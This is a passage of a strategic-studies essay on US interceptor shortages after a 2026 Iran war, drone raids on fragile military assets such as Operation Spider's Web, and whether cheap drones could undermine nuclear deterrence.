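It also cannot explain the gap between CSIS and CNN. In *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors*, Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky (2026) cited two people familiar with the Pentagon's latest inventory report. If the prewar stock was 452, using nearly 80 percent would leave little more than 90, far fewer than CSIS estimated a week earlier. CNN's sources were more optimistic than CSIS about Patriots, which may be partly because CSIS left out up to 400 older PAC-2 missiles. A US official told ABC News that the CSIS figures roughly matched estimated use (*US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates*, 2026).

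A single attack can still use up a noticeable share of the remaining interceptors. Sputnik's *US Military Fires Around 80 Scarce Missiles to Repel Single Iranian Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, said that American forces fired up to 70 Patriots and more than a dozen THAAD interceptors at one Iranian attack on facilities in Jordan in September. Seventy Patriots would be about 9 percent of the number CSIS estimated were left in July.

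Rebuilding the interceptor stockpiles will take years. Lockheed Martin was making about 650 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year in mid-2026, and half went to other countries. The American half would take more than four and a half years to replace the roughly 1,500 that American forces had used by July, even if they fired no more. The company plans to reach 2,000 a year by 2030 and to raise THAAD production from 96 a year to 400. Park expected both stockpiles to take at least three years to return to prewar levels, with THAAD recovering by the end of 2029. The first of the 3,203 Patriot interceptors requested for 2027 should arrive in May 2029.

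In July the Army awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriots (Army Times, 2026), but an order can take about 52 months from contract to final delivery. The Government Accountability Office found in November that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking production and funding to the number of munitions it needs, and that no single office was in charge of rebuilding the stock (Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war*, 2026).

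### Most of the missing interceptors did not go to drones

The American interceptor shortage mainly shows how quickly a large ballistic missile force can wear down a defense. CSIS found that American forces had rarely fired Patriots and SM-6s at cheap drones. THAAD is a defense against ballistic missiles, so its losses are not direct evidence about drones. Reports on the shortage often compare a $50,000 Shahed with a $4 million Patriot, which wrongly implies that drones emptied the American stockpile.

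American and Gulf forces used helicopters and planes with guns against drones, as well as air-to-air missiles that could cost $1 million each. The United States has plenty of those missiles, but it did not have enough cheap interceptors, such as laser-guided rockets or the Coyote, a small drone made by Raytheon. A country can build these cheaper interceptors faster than it can build THAAD interceptors. Ukraine produced more than 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025.

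Drones may still have contributed to the Patriot shortage, because Gulf states may have fired Patriots at them in the first days. If crews had fired two Patriots at each of 5 percent of the roughly 2,150 drones launched at the Gulf in the first week, they would have used 215, a third of a year's production. Gulf governments and the United States now want replacements from the same factory.

Better drone defenses would save some Patriot interceptors but would not replace those needed for ballistic missiles. Cancian and Park saw no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles because Navy ships with suitable interceptors were generally too far away. They warned that low stocks might force commanders to take more risks when deciding what to intercept.

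### Does a shortage make a defender strike first?

The argument that a shortage of interceptors encourages the defender to strike first assumes that the defender is running out of them, that attacking launch sites would reduce enemy fire by more than interceptors could, and that the defender would gain by acting before the enemy attacks. The first assumption was plausible for American ballistic missile defense in 2026, but the other two are harder to establish.

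Suppose an enemy has 1,000 missiles, a surprise attack on its launch sites would destroy 500, and each interceptor stops one missile. The table uses the threshold formula from Schelling's problem and measures losses by the number of missiles that land.

| Interceptors in stock | Missiles that land if the defender strikes first | Missiles that land if the enemy strikes first | Strike if the chance of attack exceeds |
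|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 50 | 550 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 200 | 700 | 0.29 |
| 150 | 350 | 850 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

As the defender's stock of interceptors falls, it needs to be more certain that an attack is coming before striking first makes sense. Striking first destroys 500 of the enemy's 1,000 missiles however many interceptors the defender has, but without interceptors it has little protection from the other 500. In this simple case, a shortage makes a first strike less attractive, whereas a limited missile shield makes one more attractive.

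A government that expects an interceptor shortage and considers war unavoidable has reason to start the war while its stock is high. A defender with 450 interceptors today might expect to have only 150 next year because it is using them elsewhere. In that case, 50 enemy missiles would land if it struck now, and 350 if it struck next year. An enemy that is building missiles faster than the defender can build interceptors creates a similar incentive. Such an attack would be preventive, and the most dangerous period would come before the shortage rather than during it.

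Iran's launch rates offer a partial test of whether attacking launch sites works. CSIS reported that a week into the war, drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile launches by 90 percent. The next table converts Emirati running totals, which cover a longer period, into approximate daily averages, combining ballistic and cruise missiles.

| Period in 2026 | Drones aimed at the Emirates per day | Missiles aimed at the Emirates per day |
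|---|---|---|
| February 28 to March 2 | 230 | 61 |
| March 3 to March 8 | 122 | 11 |
| March 9 to April 1 | 25 | 9 |

Missile fire dropped by about four-fifths within days, then barely changed for more than three weeks. Drone fire declined more gradually. American and Israeli strikes could have caused the early drop in missile fire by destroying launchers or keeping their crews in hiding. Another explanation, from CSIS, is that Iran opened with a massive wave to overwhelm the defenses and then settled into a pace it could sustain. Iran may also have redirected its fire from the Emirates to other countries. The launch figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

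Even if attacks on launch sites caused most of the decline, they did not end the threat. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 39 days, yet the Emirates still reported 27 to 42 drones a day from March 28 to April 1. In September, Iran launched an attack that reportedly led American forces to fire more than 80 interceptors. Destroying factories may not cut off supply either, because debris found in the Emirates suggests that Iran may have fired at least one Russian-built Geran-2.

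The timing of Iran's fire is also a problem for the argument for striking first. Its heaviest fire came right after the surprise attack. Without that attack, Iran might have fired even more from undamaged launchers at a time of its choosing, or it might not have fired at all. Striking first therefore meant accepting a certain harm for an uncertain benefit, as Betts warned. His objection no longer applies once a war has begun, when destroying launchers is an obvious way to save interceptors, but an attack at that point is not a first strike.

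There is also no good evidence that a shortage of interceptors led the United States to start this war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Iran's missiles and missile factories among the original targets, and the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that Iran had expanded missile production after the June 2025 war. That fits a preventive motive, since more Iranian missiles would have strained American defenses more every year. But Hegseth's stated aims also included destroying Iran's navy and keeping Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and a government with those aims would have attacked launchers anyway to protect its own forces.

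American leaders knew about the shortage before they went to war. In late December 2025, two months before the United States attacked Iran, General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, warned that the Army would be short of missile defense munitions into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* (2026). The warning may have given some officials a reason to act before the shortage grew, but their public statements don't show that it did.

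The evidence that the shortage later held Washington back is stronger. Cohen and colleagues reported that commanders had called the munitions stockpile "dangerously low" and that the issue came up shortly before Trump canceled new strikes on Iran at the start of August. It was at least the second time in recent weeks that senior military advisers had raised it while discussing escalation. Cancian told ABC News that munitions were probably one factor, but not the only one, in the decision to pause the air campaign (*Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026)). He expected the effect on stockpiles to be a factor in every decision about using force for the next five years.

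The administration disputes this account. Trump denied reports of significant shortages (CBS News' *Trump denies U.S. running low on some munitions* (2026)), and his ambassador to the United Nations, Mike Waltz, said the military had everything it needed for the campaign. Both had reason to say so even if it was false, because admitting a shortage during a war would encourage Iran. The Pentagon's inspector general later described "strategic inventory shortfalls" (CBS News' *Pentagon inspector general says $22.3B spent on Iran war munitions* (2026)). The pause in August therefore supports the prediction that low stocks make a government more cautious, but Trump was also pursuing a deal with Iran at the time.

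### Could another country exploit the gap?

A country other than Iran might see the low stockpile as an opportunity. American stocks will take years to recover, and Park calls this period a "window of vulnerability" for a possible war in the western Pacific, where China has thousands of missiles. An attack timed to exploit this period would be preventive.

There is good evidence that Patriots, THAAD interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles will all take years to replace, and the United States would need the same weapons against China. Tomahawks would help American forces strike from outside the range of Chinese air defenses. Japan's order for 400 of them may also arrive late. In March the United States may have moved parts of a THAAD battery from South Korea to the Middle East. If so, the war weakened defenses in Asia directly as well as using up spare missiles.

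China can also easily learn about the shortage. Its state news agency, Xinhua, repeated CNN's figures within a day in *U.S. military exhausts nearly 80 pct of interceptors for key missile defense* (2026). But published estimates vary so widely that a Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the United States has more than 250 THAAD interceptors or fewer than 100. Secrecy about the true number might deter a cautious planner but encourage an optimistic one.

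China's incentive to attack during a temporary American shortage depends on how the overall military balance is changing. According to CSIS, American stocks were already too small for a war with China before February 2026, and the Iran war reduced them further. If American production grows as planned, China might prefer to fight before 2030. But if Chinese leaders expect their own forces to improve faster than American ones, they gain by waiting, even while American stocks recover.

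Cancian and Park suggest another reason for China to wait. American forces have fought recently in Iran, Venezuela and the Red Sea, while China last fought a war in 1979, when it performed poorly against Vietnam. They think this difference in experience may preserve deterrence until the stockpile recovers. Their hope is reasonable, but it depends on Chinese leaders doubting their own forces, and leaders who want a war may underestimate how much experience matters.

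The argument so far is based on what China could do, not on evidence that it has decided to attack. CSIS infers the danger from stockpiles and delivery schedules. China had not attacked Taiwan by early December 2026, but nine months without an attack is only modest evidence that the gap is harmless, because an invasion would take a long time to prepare and the shortage should last until about 2029.

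Russia can benefit from an interceptor shortage without starting another war. Ukraine has received more than 600 Patriot interceptors from the United States and other allies, and President Zelensky has pointed out that every one fired in the Middle East is one fewer that Ukraine can obtain. A smaller supply makes each Russian ballistic missile more likely to get through. Russia therefore has reason to keep firing them while American stocks are low, and less reason to accept a ceasefire that would last until manufacturers replenish those stocks.

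## How fragile expensive military assets have become

A shortage of interceptors is most dangerous for a country whose valuable equipment is easy to wreck. A military asset is fragile when it is exposed (an enemy can find it and get a weapon to it), soft (a small warhead can disable it) and slow to replace (its owner would have to fight without it for months or years).

| Asset | Exposed? | Soft? | Slow to replace? |
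|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber parked outdoors | Yes | Yes, especially with full tanks | Yes |
| Missile defense radar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runway | Yes | Yes | No, engineers can fill craters in hours |
| Missile silo | Yes | No | Yes |
| Submarine at sea | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drone hidden in a truck | No | Yes | No |

The three conditions multiply:

Expected time lost = chance of a hit × chance that a hit disables the asset × time to replace it

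Suppose a radar has a 30 percent chance of being hit, a hit has an 80 percent chance of disabling it, and a replacement takes three years to arrive. The expected loss is 8.6 months of coverage. If a spare could arrive in a month, the expected loss would be about a week. Price affects the expected loss indirectly, because armed forces buy few spares of anything that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

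### Operation Spider's Web

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had hidden in trucks. President Zelensky said the operation had taken a year and a half to prepare. Agents smuggled drone parts into Russia, assembled them and hid the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, an ordinary cargo on Russian roads. Hired drivers, who apparently knew nothing about the drones, learned by phone where to stop. The roofs then opened by remote control.

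The drones needed very little range because trucks carried them close to their targets. One truck stopped seven kilometers from Belaya, a bomber base in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Pilots in Ukraine steered the drones toward weak points such as the fuel tanks in the wings, and software could take over if the connection failed. Each drone could carry only about three kilograms, which was enough partly because some of the bombers already had missiles on board and, judging by the fireballs, full tanks. A fueled and armed aircraft is easier to destroy than an empty one, so raising readiness in a crisis can make an air force more fragile.

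The results varied widely among the five bases. Drones destroyed bombers at Belaya and at Olenya, in the Arctic. At Ivanovo they reached two A-50 radar planes, at least one of which had no engines. At Dyagilevo they burned only grass, and the attack on Ukrainka, in the Far East, failed when the truck caught fire.

| Who counted | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 | No separate figure |
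| Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council | No separate figure | At least 13 |
| US officials speaking to Reuters | About 20 | About 10 |
| Independent analysts using satellite images | No agreed figure | 10–13 |

The counts of destroyed aircraft are similar. Most of the disagreement is about how many others the drones damaged, which is hard to judge from overhead images. Russia confirmed damage at Olenya and Belaya but gave no total.

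A dozen aircraft for 117 drones is about one for every ten drones, the same rate as in the earlier example of 100 parked aircraft. But these drones did not succeed or fail independently, since a single fire saved a whole base. Even at Belaya, the raid destroyed only seven or eight of the 48 bombers an open-source project had counted there the day before.

Ukraine valued the damage to the 41 Russian aircraft at $7 billion. The 117 drones cost about $2,000 each, or $234,000 in total, so the ratio of damage to drone cost was about 30,000 to 1. If only 12 of the aircraft were total losses, and all were worth the same, the damage falls to about $2 billion. If the trucks, agents and 18 months of work cost, say, $20 million, the ratio drops to about 100 to 1. That is still an excellent trade for Ukraine, and Russia cannot buy replacements for the bombers it lost, because its factories stopped making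 both types decades ago.

### Drones hidden inside Iran

Less than two weeks later, Israel opened its war on Iran with drones that were already in the country. According to *Spectacular Drone Strikes and the Future Sanctuary of the U.S. Homeland* (Poznansky and Sand, 2025), the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had started planning several years earlier. It moved explosives and quadcopter parts into Iran in suitcases, trucks and shipping containers, partly through business partners who did not know what they were carrying. Agents collected the parts and passed them to teams whose leaders had trained in third countries.

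When the war began, the small drones disabled air defenses and ballistic missile launchers. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* credits these close-range attacks with letting Israel's long-range weapons reach their targets unimpeded. Nobody outside Israel can say how much of that success was due to the drones, because Israel also used its air force and missiles launched from inside Iran.

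The Israeli operation was closer to a disarming first strike than the Ukrainian one was. Ukraine hit bombers that had been attacking it for more than three years. Israel used its drones in the first hours of a war it started, and had aircraft ready to fly through the gap they made in air defenses.

### Ships in the Black Sea

Missiles did much of the damage to Russia's Black Sea Fleet, which is often cited as another example of expensive assets losing to cheap machines. The table lists some of the best-known losses and the weapons that Ukraine or its allies said were responsible. Russia blamed the *Moskva*'s sinking on a fire.

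| Date | Ship | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Landing ship *Saratov*, in port | Ballistic missile |
| April 2022 | Cruiser *Moskva*, the flagship, at sea | Two anti-ship missiles |
| September 2023 | Landing ship *Minsk* and submarine *Rostov-on-Don*, in dry dock | Cruise missiles |
| December 2023 | Landing ship *Novocherkassk*, in port | Cruise missiles |
| February 2024 | Missile boat *Ivanovets* and landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* | Naval drones |
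| March 2024 | Patrol ship *Sergei Kotov* | Naval drones |

The naval drones were small uncrewed boats packed with explosives. They cost a few hundred thousand dollars each, far less than a warship but more than most flying drones. Several had to attack together to sink one ship.

The fleet was fragile partly because Russia could not reinforce it. Turkey controls the only way into the Black Sea and closed it to the warships of both sides in 2022. Russia eventually moved most of its larger ships from Crimea to Novorossiysk, farther from Ukraine. The losses show that a country with almost no navy can drive back a stronger fleet, but they came over two years of war, so they are weak evidence of what a surprise attack could do in a day.

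### American bases in the Gulf

In 2026 Iran attacked American military assets on a larger scale. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post analysis of satellite images, counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American sites by mid-April. Most of the images came from Iranian state-affiliated media, and the reporters checked them against European satellite data. Mark Cancian, who reviewed the images for the Post, saw no stray craters that would indicate misses.

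Military Times' *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (2026) described how Iran targeted the equipment that American forces use to detect threats, refuel aircraft and direct air operations. On March 13 a strike damaged five refueling tankers at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Two weeks later another hit an E-3 Sentry, a radar plane used to direct air battles. The United States had only 17 E-3s at the start of the year, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. *US Air Operations Center in Qatar Was Severely Damaged by Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Iran also scored a direct hit on the center from which the United States has run its Middle East air campaigns.

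Yet attacks on bases account for a minority of the known aircraft losses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 aircraft lost or damaged by early October. Iran hit 15 of them at bases, including eight F-15s that soon returned to service. More may have been hit at bases, because the list does not give locations for 45 MQ-9 Reaper drones. American and allied forces destroyed nine of the 81, three in the Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident and six that American troops blew up during a rescue.

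It is also hard to say how much of the damage cheap drones caused. Ballistic missiles damaged the eight F-15s and an A-10 attack plane, according to *Iran Damages US A-10, F-15s with Missile Attack on Air Base* (Gordon, 2026). A US official said the strike that hit the E-3 involved both a missile and drones (Amiri and Madhani, *U.S. troops wounded, planes damaged in Iranian strike on Saudi air base*). The role of drones is clearer elsewhere. A drone attack killed six Americans at an operations center in Kuwait that had little overhead protection, and video reviewed by ABC News (2026) shows what appears to be a drone hitting a radome, the protective shell over an antenna, at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain.

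Radars are the most fragile of these assets. In the first days of the war, Iran destroyed an AN/TPY-2, the radar that guides THAAD interceptors, in Jordan. Officials had initially reported that defenses intercepted both Iranian strikes recorded there, according to ARY News' *Iran destroys $300M US missile defence radar in Jordan*. By TWZ's count, 16 of these radars have been built for all customers. Price estimates range from $250 million to about $500 million, and a new one takes years to deliver. Radars are hard to armor because their signals must pass through any covering. TWZ judges that a drone with a grenade-sized charge could disable some large radars for a long time.

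The Congressional Budget Office estimated that replacing the equipment lost by August 1 would cost between $1.9 billion and $3.3 billion, far less than the $22.3 billion the Pentagon's inspector general reported for munitions.

### From fragile assets to a first strike

Fragility gives a state a reason to strike first only if several other things are true. The assets must be in the open when the attack comes, and the attacker must get close enough to hit them. The method must work much better the first time than later. The losses must change the course of the war, and the victim must be unable to do the same in return.

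Expensive aircraft are often parked in the open. Russia left its bombers outdoors in the fourth year of its war with Ukraine, a country known for its drones. The Post found that the E-3 had parked repeatedly on the same unprotected taxiway. TWZ's *Images Purportedly Show E-3 Sentry Totally Destroyed From Iranian Strike* describes aircraft spread across the Saudi base, with the E-3s on isolated taxiways, apparently to limit the damage from an attack, so their placement was not simple carelessness. Spacing aircraft apart keeps one large warhead from destroying several of them, but it protects them much less against accurate weapons that each aim at a single plane.

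Whether an attacker can get close is more disputed. *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025), by Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Joshua Schwartz, argues that expensive systems are vulnerable to cheap, precise weapons "no matter how deep into a country's territory they are." A country used to need long-range missiles or bombers to attack an airfield in Siberia, but Ukraine did it with quadcopters and rented transport. Almost every country has roads that carry thousands of ordinary trucks, which could hide such drones.

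Poznansky and Sand, who teach at the US Naval War College, answer that the drones were the easy part of both operations, which also needed detailed intelligence, skilled agents and years of secret work. One unlucky discovery could have ended either operation. Israel had the Mossad, one of the world's best intelligence services, and the Ukrainians knew Russia's language and culture. Poznansky and Sand compare such raids to the most destructive cyberattacks, which remain rare even though minor hacking is constant.

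Their argument weakens the claim that almost anyone can carry out such an attack, but it is less reassuring for major powers, because the United States, China and Russia all have large intelligence services and years to prepare. Depth no longer makes an attack impossible, though it still makes one slower and riskier to arrange and gives the defender more chances to discover it.

Poznansky and Sand also say that hidden drones, like cyberweapons, are "burned once deployed." After a raid, police search trucks, commanders move aircraft and crews put up nets, so the same method works less well the next time. They conclude that such raids are most useful at the start of a war or during a long one. At the start, the most aircraft are parked in known places and the attacker's other forces are ready to exploit the damage.

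As with a secret new model of drone, that is no reason to start the war if the weapons would work just as well after the other side attacked. The incentive to strike first depends on how much less effective they would be once war had begun. Suppose that a state loses 100 points if there is a war, minus one point for every enemy aircraft its hidden drones destroy, and that the drones would destroy 40 in a surprise attack. The table uses the threshold formula from Schelling's problem and gives peace a value of 0.

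| Aircraft the drones could still destroy after an enemy attack | Result of striking first | Result of being struck first | Strike if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −60 | −60 | 1 |
| 20 | −60 | −80 | 0.75 |
| 10 | −60 | −90 | 0.67 |
| 0 | −60 | −100 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the drones can be used only once, but fear of attack gives the state no reason to strike first. The pressure to strike first appears in the lower rows, where an enemy that has gone to war closes its borders, searches vehicles and scatters its aircraft. Spider's Web suggests that such precautions often fail, since Ukraine smuggled in its drones and launched them while Russia was already fighting a full-scale war. Israel's drones also worked, even though Iran had 12 days to learn from the Ukrainian raid. A raid mainly exposes one network of agents and trucks and ends the victim's complacency.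 Other countries may remain just as vulnerable.

Evidence that such losses change a war is mixed. Horowitz wrote in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare* that the raid would not alter the balance along the front. The raid may have reduced Russia's missile attacks for a time, but within a week Russia was again firing cruise missiles from bombers. Cancian and other experts who spoke to the Post agreed with Park that the damage to bases in the Gulf had done little to slow American bombing. Some of the buildings Iran hit were probably empty, and American forces may have let some missiles land on unimportant targets to save interceptors.

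Iran still caused serious disruption. Commanders moved most of their people out of several bases, and the naval headquarters in Bahrain relocated to Florida. Israel's raid had the largest military effect of these cases because Israeli aircraft exploited the damage at once. Destroying a radar is most useful in the hours before its owner can cover the gap, so a state with no larger force ready to follow gains much less from striking first.

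The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the victim cannot retaliate. Iran answered Israel's surprise attack of June 2025 with hundreds of ballistic missiles. In February 2026 the United States and Israel struck first again, and Iran then did all the damage to American bases described above. The fragile tankers and radars belonged to the side that had attacked, so their fragility increased the losses from striking first. That risk did not deter the United States, which went to war knowing that its bases were within range.

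Russia could not retaliate in kind for Ukraine's attacks on its bombers and warships, because Ukraine had no heavy bombers and almost no large warships to lose. A state with few fragile assets has less to fear from an exchange of such attacks than one that depends on carriers, tankers and large air bases. But its opponent can retaliate by other means, as Russia did by attacking Ukrainian cities.

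### Shelters, nets and decoys

Countries can make exposed assets less vulnerable. Horowitz expected Spider's Web to encourage countries to build shelters, spread out their forces and buy cheaper defenses against drones. Poznansky and Sand note that small drones carry so little explosive that even light protection may defeat them.

Officials within the US Air Force disagree about how much protection to build. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the service's top officer, said in Breaking Defense's *USAF Chief Wilsbach on hardened shelters, T-7 flight and F-35 delays* (2026) that he did not want to spend much on hardened shelters, because he thinks an enemy can destroy anything less than about 100 feet underground and a shelter cannot move. He would rather spend the money on shooting down incoming weapons. He does favor nets, which can keep a drone worth a few hundred dollars away from a $2 billion aircraft.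 By November the service had tentative plans to put nets over F-35 fighters in Florida, according to *Netting To Shield F-35s At Tyndall AFB From Drone Attacks* (Trevithick, 2026).

*Hardened Shelters Critical To Survival Of USAF's Tanker Fleet* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that an independent study came to the opposite conclusion about refueling tankers and called for hardened shelters to keep an enemy from knocking them out before they take off.

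A shelter can be worthwhile even though, as Wilsbach points out, no affordable one will survive a direct hit from a powerful missile. It stops small drones and fragments, and it forces the enemy to use a large, accurate missile on each shelter. If there are more shelters than aircraft, some of those missiles will hit empty shelters.

The value of protection also depends on how likely war is. Suppose a shelter would cut a $100 million aircraft's chance of destruction in an attack from 30 percent to 5 percent. It would save $25 million on average if an attack were certain, but only $2.5 million if the chance of an attack during the shelter's life were 10 percent. If a $400,000 mesh screen worked as well as the shelter against small drones, it would pay for itself even if the chance of a drone attack were 2 percent. This favors mesh screens for almost every valuable aircraft within reach of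 small drones, and concrete shelters for bases where war is more likely or the aircraft are especially hard to replace.

Decoys make an attacker waste weapons. If the attacker cannot tell real aircraft from fakes, one fake for each real aircraft halves the expected losses. Russia may have benefited by accident at Ivanovo, where Ukraine used drones against a radar plane without engines. Cancian suggested that American commanders may have made empty parts of their Gulf bases look occupied. A fake that looks real in a satellite image may not fool a pilot watching live video from a drone a few meters away, so decoys need more detail against small drones than against missiles aimed at coordinates.

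### Guarding bases and finding hidden drones

Because of the damage in the Gulf, the Air Force announced plans in September 2026 to take over defending its own bases against air attack, a job it had largely left to the Army. Altman (2026) reported in *Air Force Announces New Plans To Take Over Defending Its Own Bases* that the service's top officer acknowledged that the lack of such defenses had contributed to the destruction. The service is creating a career field for "point defense," the protection of a particular site, and wants guns, short-range missiles, jammers and perhaps lasers. It is also looking for swarms of AI-controlled drones to help guard bases, according to Peck (2026) in *US Air Force seeks 'rapidly deployable' drone swarms for base security*.

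These are mostly plans, and equipping every base against small drones would cost billions of dollars. US Northern Command, which coordinates counter-drone defense at home, has shown interest in portable kits that a trained crew could fly to a threatened base. This would cost much less, but it would work only if someone learned about the threat in time.

A raid like Spider's Web takes so long to prepare that investigators have a chance to discover it. Russian authorities suspect a man who opened a freight business in Chelyabinsk in October 2024 and bought several trucks that December, six months before the attack. If an 18-month operation has a 5 percent chance of being discovered each month, it has about a 40 percent chance of staying secret. If the monthly risk doubles to 10 percent, the chance of staying secret falls to about 15 percent. Poznansky and Sand therefore want closer cooperation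 between the military, intelligence agencies and the police, and support the American government's power to block foreign purchases of land near military sites.

Better counterintelligence protects every base at once, which nets and guns cannot do, but it carries a risk during a crisis. A government that finds a truck full of enemy drones beside a bomber base will not know how many other trucks there are or when their drones were due to launch, and it may conclude that an attack is imminent. The side that planted the drones may learn that one team has gone silent and feel pressure to use the rest before the police find them.

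### Dispersal can look like an attack

Spreading aircraft across many airfields makes them harder to find and leaves fewer at each one for an attacker to destroy. But each new airfield needs fuel, crews and its own defenses. Basing aircraft farther away is safer but reduces the time they can spend over their targets. Maximilian Bremer, a retired Air Force officer, told the Post that the choice is between pulling back, which limits the ability to fight, and staying put, which means accepting casualties.

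Dispersal is also ambiguous, since governments move their aircraft both when they expect to be attacked and when they are about to attack and expect retaliation. In June 2025, satellite images showed that dozens of American aircraft had left al-Udeid Air Base in Qatar. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites days later, so the move was not simply a precaution.

Observers can misread a military move even after it has happened. When Russia shifted bombers east after Spider's Web, some reports described the move as protection against another raid, but a former intelligence analyst said it might have been a planned rotation.

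Dispersing aircraft looks more alarming to a rival if frightened but peaceful governments rarely do it. Suppose one side thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is about to attack, and that a government planning an attack would disperse its aircraft 90 percent of the time. If a merely frightened government would do so 20 percent of the time, seeing a dispersal raises the estimated chance of attack to 53 percent. If it would do so 60 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to 27 percent. A government that would strike at any chance above 40 percent would therefore start a war only in the first case.

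Air forces can make dispersal less alarming by practicing it often in peacetime. Permanent shelters avoid the problem because the aircraft inside do not have to move. But an attacker can use routine exercises as cover. Egypt did so before its attack on Israel in October 1973, and Russia described the troops it was massing near Ukraine in early 2022 as taking part in exercises.

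## Whether cheap drones could disarm a nuclear power

In June 2025, an attack with 117 drones destroyed bombers at Belaya and Olenya, including some that belonged to Russia's nuclear forces. A much larger number of drones might seem able to destroy the rest of those forces, which would give the attacker an enormous first-strike advantage. To escape retaliation, the attacker would have to defeat its enemy's second-strike capability, the nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still do unacceptable damage in return.

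### What an attacker would have to destroy

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy described three ways to disarm a nuclear power. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the links that carry launch orders, or build missile defenses able to stop whatever survived. Strategists use the term "counterforce" for an attack on an enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear forces.

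Disarming Russia, for example, would be a large task. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a table by Hans Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, lists 595 launchers, counting each bomber and each long-range missile as one.

| Force | Launchers | Share of total | Can an attacker find it? | Could a small drone disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 60 | 10% | Yes, when parked | Yes |
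| Missiles in silos | 126 | 21% | Yes, silos cannot move | Very unlikely |
| Missiles on road-mobile launchers | 198 | 33% | Yes in garrison, rarely once dispersed | Probably |
| Missiles on 13 submarines | 208 | 35% | Yes in port, rarely at sea | Perhaps in port, not at sea |

The other three launchers hold missiles that would broadcast launch orders if normal communications failed.

Destroying most of these would not be enough. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of the 198 mobile launchers, about ten would survive on average, and most types carry up to three warheads each. The chance of destroying all 198 would be about one in 26,000. Even at 99 percent per launcher, it would be only 14 percent.

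The attacker would also have to hit every target at nearly the same moment, which is hard for cheap drones. Ukraine's quadcopters arrived within minutes only because trucks had brought them close. A Shahed can be launched from much farther away, but at 180 kilometers per hour it needs more than five hours to fly 1,000 kilometers. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes.

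### Bombers

Fabian Hoffmann, who writes about missiles, worked out what the raid had done to Russia's nuclear forces in *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* Bombers make up about 10 percent of Russia's roughly 700 strategic delivery vehicles, by his count, and he estimated that Ukraine had eliminated at least 18 percent of the bombers. The share of all delivery vehicles lost was therefore

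0.10 × 0.18 = 0.018, or about 2 percent

The true share was probably lower. Hoffmann assumed that Russia lost about 20 bombers, which is 18 percent of its fleet only if the fleet had about 110. He seems to have included the Tu-22M3, a shorter-range bomber that Russia's arms treaties with the United States did not count as strategic. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) counted seven destroyed Tu-95s in satellite images, the only strategic bombers known to be total losses. Those seven bombers were about 1 percent of Russia's launchers.

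*Current status*, a running tally by the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, lists 47 Russian bombers, while another estimate is 60. Even if Ukraine had destroyed every one, Russia would have kept about 90 percent of its launchers and nearly 1,600 of the roughly 1,800 strategic warheads that Kristensen and colleagues count as deployed.

Hoffmann doubts that Russia ever expected its bombers to survive a nuclear war. They are slow to get into the air, take hours to reach their targets and sit unprotected at a few bases. He thinks Ukraine probably hit the most usable part of the fleet, since some of the aircraft were fueled. But he thinks the loss mattered more for Russia's conventional missile attacks than for its nuclear deterrent.

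Russia has since moved its bombers, with mixed results for their safety. Kristensen and colleagues found its Tu-160s scattered among several bases, but a large majority of its Tu-95s were at Ukrainka, in the Far East. Ukrainka is far from Ukraine, but it escaped attack in 2025 only because a truck caught fire.

A successful raid on bombers could lead to a larger missile force. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, pointed out that Russia could compensate for lost bombers by strengthening its land-based and submarine forces. The New START treaty, which limited both countries' deployed warheads, expired in February 2026. Russia has indicated it will keep to the limits for now, but Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent by loading stored warheads onto existing launchers.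 Loading the bombers would take hours or days, the submarines months and the land-based missiles years.

### Silos and mobile launchers

Missile silos are easy to find but very hard to destroy. According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), destroying one takes a nearly direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. A drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive might damage vehicles and equipment on the surface, but the missile would survive, and its owner would then have reason to expect a larger attack. Russia is also fitting its silos with new air defenses, automated grenade launchers and remote-controlled machine guns.

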